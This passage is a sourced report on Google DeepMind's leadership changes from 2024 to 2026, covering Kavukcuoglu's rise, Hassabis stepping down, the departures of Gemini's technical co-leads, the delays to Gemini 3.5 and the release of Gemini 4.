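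The merger probably reduced one old source of conflict, the competition between Brain and DeepMind for chips. Shazeer, formerly of Brain, argued in the 2026 conversation that one unified team was "much better" than five small ones. But the shortage continued. In 2026 researchers were frustrated by limited access to TPUs while Google's cloud business sold the same chips to rivals such as Anthropic, CNBC reported, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Google divided its capacity among research, products and cloud customers years ahead, but a source told CNBC that the priorities could change with little notice. Better relations between the two laboratories could hardly have solved the shortage, which persisted even though Alphabet had spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025.

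Rivals' job offers also contributed to departures and had little to do with culture. The employees who spoke to Nolan attributed departures to aggressive recruitment, frustration at falling behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Carlini did cite the merger, but he also had good alternatives. He had the job at Anthropic and potential funding for his own security non-profit, and he briefly considered a university post. He called it a "huge privilege" to be able to leave an otherwise fantastic job over what he described as a mild annoyance. Researchers with the same complaint and fewer options may well have stayed and said nothing in public.

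## How the leadership changed, 2024 to 2026

After the 2023 merger, some of the groups that built Google's AI models or turned them into products were still outside Google DeepMind. Pichai moved several of them into it in 2024, which gave Hassabis more formal authority. But in practice, control of Gemini was passing to Kavukcuoglu, who took over the whole unit in August 2026.

### The reorganisations of 2024

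In April 2024 Pichai transferred the remaining model-building teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind. He wanted to concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place", according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. The move would also give Google's product divisions a single source of models. Google Research kept computing systems, basic work on machine learning and algorithms, and applied science. The merger had evidently not ended the division of effort that Dean complained about in his memo, since Research had kept building its own models for another year.

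The Responsible AI teams, which Pichai had left in Google Research in 2023, moved at the same time because he wanted them closer to the people building the models. Earlier that year, Google had paused Gemini's image generator because it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which Pichai called "completely unacceptable". The transfer gave these teams earlier access to new models but also put them under the executives responsible for releasing those models.

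Noam Shazeer became the third technical co-lead in August 2024, alongside Dean and Vinyals. Shazeer, whom Luan had wanted Google to back years earlier, had first joined Google in 2000 and left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google had discussed investing hundreds of millions of dollars in the company. Instead, it paid billions to license Character.AI's technology and hire Shazeer and a handful of his colleagues, according to the Reuters report *Google appoints former Character.AI founder as co-lead of its AI models* (Cai, 2024). The reported price was $2.7 billion.

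Hassabis still did not run the Gemini app, the chatbot formerly called Bard, which belonged to the search and advertising division until Pichai moved its team into Google DeepMind on 17 October 2024. Pichai told employees in *The AI opportunity* (2024) that the change would bring new models to the app faster and make post-training more efficient. Martin Peers of The Information called it the belated correction of a mistake. He thought Pichai had held Google back against OpenAI by putting Hassabis in charge of AI research in 2023 without giving him control over how the products reached the public.

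Hassabis may have asked for the change. According to one account in Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026), he demanded and got more control after the trouble with the image generator. The October transfer fits that account, although Pichai gave only practical reasons. Search also used Google's AI models, but it went to another executive, Nick Fox, rather than to Hassabis.

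### Kavukcuoglu's rise

In April 2025 Josh Woodward, the head of Google Labs, took over the Gemini app. On 11 June Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, a new post with the rank of senior vice-president. His job was to get Gemini into the company's products faster. According to *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025), published by Semafor, he had already been doing some of this informally by briefing product managers on what the models would soon be able to do.

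After the appointment, Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Hassabis as Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, a post he kept, according to *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (Babu and Cai, 2025). He also moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. The person closest to Gemini's daily management was now eight time zones away from Hassabis, who stayed in London.

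By then, Hassabis had begun to withdraw. Two people familiar with his thinking told Semafor in August 2026 that he had spent at least a year handing Gemini and the consumer AI strategy to Kavukcuoglu. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Hassabis got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and that nobody had pushed him out.

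### From Gemini 3 to the delays of 2026

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Cai reported that the industry widely thought Google had closed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer were the technical co-leads throughout, and the team also had a chief architect in California and a chief executive in London.

Google did not stay ahead for long. At Google I/O in May 2026, Pichai promised the next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and never released the model. In August the strongest Gemini model on the market was a smaller one, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the head of the testing company Artificial Analysis told Nolan ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

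Three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If that date is right, Google was already neglecting coding while it was preparing its most successful model. Google conceded that it needed to improve at coding and at agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

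Shazeer announced on 17 June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, less than two years after his return. He wrote that he was "incredibly proud" of the team at Google, and Google thanked him for his work (Dey and Cai, 2026, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*). The same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Alex Turner, from the AI safety team, resigned that month over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. He had tried to win Dean's support before he left.

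### The changes of 5 August 2026

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two messages to staff that Google published on 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. He would advise Google DeepMind's leaders but have few direct reports.

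Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai, and remained chief AI architect. Pichai's message put him in charge of:

- the development of the Gemini models;
- frontier AI research;
- the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers.

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would also have the final say on major decisions in the laboratory. He did not get the chief executive title. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that some employees took this as a sign that the unit was losing influence within Google. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Mountain View and that Google was absorbing the laboratory. Google disputed this and said the unit would keep its own leadership and research freedom, with Hassabis and many of its leaders still in London.

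Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence felt "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He also wanted to speed up work at Isomorphic, because he had long considered human health the most important use of AI. He wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, and had been "for a while". This supports reports that he had already handed over much of the work.

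Dean left the same day, after 27 years at Google, to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Pichai mentioned one other founder, the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* pointed out that the company's website listed two more, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Pichai's message therefore did not mention that both of Gemini's remaining technical co-leads were leaving. Vinyals wrote in his farewell that the person who had brought him to Google was now challenging him "to take the next leap".

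Dean told The New York Times that he left because a company outside Google could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. The parting seems to have been friendly, since Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop and Google agreed to supply its computers. The Information reported internal talk that Dean had become less central to Gemini by then, though employees still revered him.

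All three of Gemini's technical leads had left Google by the evening of 5 August. Kavukcuoglu had been a program lead, not a technical lead, so Constantin's description of him as the only Gemini co-lead still at Google is true only if "co-lead" includes program leads.

A Google spokesperson told Axios that Hassabis's move and Dean's departure were not connected. The known dates are consistent with that, since Hassabis had been withdrawing for at least a year and the four founders had come up with Discovery Loop only weeks earlier. But Google did not explain why it announced both on the same day, and the two decisions could still share a background. Both men left a laboratory that was behind its competitors and had lost a co-lead in June.

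### Reuters' account of 12 August

A week later Reuters published the most detailed account of how Gemini had been run. For Cai, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development gave interviews. None gave their names, and the number behind each claim varies a good deal:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of model development more than a year before August 2026 | 5 |
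| After his 2025 promotion, he became the central figure in Gemini while some other leaders lost influence | 4 |
| Google lagged because of old structural problems, and its bureaucracy slowed releases | 4 |
| Staff under some of the departing leaders had enjoyed unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini | 3 |
| Hassabis reduced his part in managing Gemini soon after starting it in 2023 and left the job to deputies | 2 |
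| Scarce compute and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders left fewer resources for areas such as coding | 2 |
| Google delayed its flagship model after internal tests showed it behind in areas such as coding | 2 |
| Google was moving several non-technical teams out of the laboratory and into its corporate structure | 2 |
| Sergey Brin urged key staff to put everything into Gemini | 2 |
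| Brin supported Kavukcuoglu | 1 |
| Brin pushed for more resources for AI that can improve itself | 1 |
| Some London leaders lost influence over Gemini's technical direction as Hassabis withdrew and Kavukcuoglu moved | 1 |
| Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, was the main contact for Google's cloud division even before he moved | 1 |
| Leaders of the cloud division expected his appointment to ease disputes over TPUs | 1 |

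Google declined to comment on Brin's role, the changes to the laboratory's structure, the staff's concerns or the explanations for why it fell behind.

The claim that Kavukcuoglu was already running model development has the most sources and the best support elsewhere. Semafor's two sources and Peers of The Information described much the same arrangement, and Hassabis's message is consistent with it. It is less certain when Hassabis began delegating. Reuters' two sources said it was soon after the project started in 2023, while the account from Semafor's sources went back only about a year from August 2026. Between those dates, Pichai also put Hassabis in charge of the Gemini app. Perhaps Hassabis was formally gaining teams while his deputies did more of the managing.

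Only one person told Reuters that London's leaders had lost influence over Gemini. The engineers who spoke to Nolan had a similar impression of the laboratory as a whole, but Google denied it.

The two people who described disagreements among project leaders did not say in print who had disagreed with whom. The disagreements were not necessarily between Brain and DeepMind, since all three technical co-leads had worked at Brain at some point and Vinyals had belonged to both laboratories. The leaders could just as well have been competing for chips for different parts of the project.

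Gemini 3 is the main difficulty for this explanation. Google was also short of compute in 2025, and the project had the same three technical co-leads, yet it caught up. Disagreement and scarcity evidently did not stop the team from building a strong general model. The two sources claimed only that these problems harmed coding, which may still be true if the leaders could not agree to take chips from other work.

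It is also hard to blame Hassabis alone, because Kavukcuoglu was in charge of model development by the summer of 2025, according to Reuters' five sources. One engineer says Google began to neglect coding that summer. Pichai had just told Kavukcuoglu to get Gemini into more products. In August 2026 Kavukcuoglu gained the final say, with fewer senior colleagues left to argue with him, but a change of leader could not fix the shortage of chips. Pichai had told investors in July that Google would keep building computing capacity to relieve it.

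At a laboratory-wide meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that their daily work would not change, three people said. Staff also heard the news about the non-technical teams at the meeting. Google did not immediately say what would happen to the groups whose leaders had left, and some members of those groups feared losing the freedom to do research outside Gemini.

### Gemini 4 and the team after August

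Kavukcuoglu has been the public head of Gemini since the reorganisation. In September he said at a conference that the next flagship was nearly ready, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. He also signed the 30 September announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and a 13 October post opening the model to everyone. The October post is the latest public evidence of who leads the work. Tulsee Doshi is head of Gemini products. The August messages did not name successors to Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, and Hassabis referred only to "the leads".

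Google first gave Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners while it carried out more tests. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, that Google said the model led on some tests of coding and office work and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several of them. Google made these comparisons itself, against the competing models as of September. Doshi said many employees relied on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems. Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported the same day that some employees had found its performance lacking in internal tests. Google called that report inaccurate.

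By Google's figures, the team had recovered much of its lost standing in coding. Kavukcuoglu's new position can explain only part of this improvement, because Google was already training Gemini 4 when it reorganised the laboratory. Hassabis praised the model's progress in his message of 5 August, and Argon appeared eight weeks later, so much of the work on Argon probably dates from before Dean and Vinyals left.
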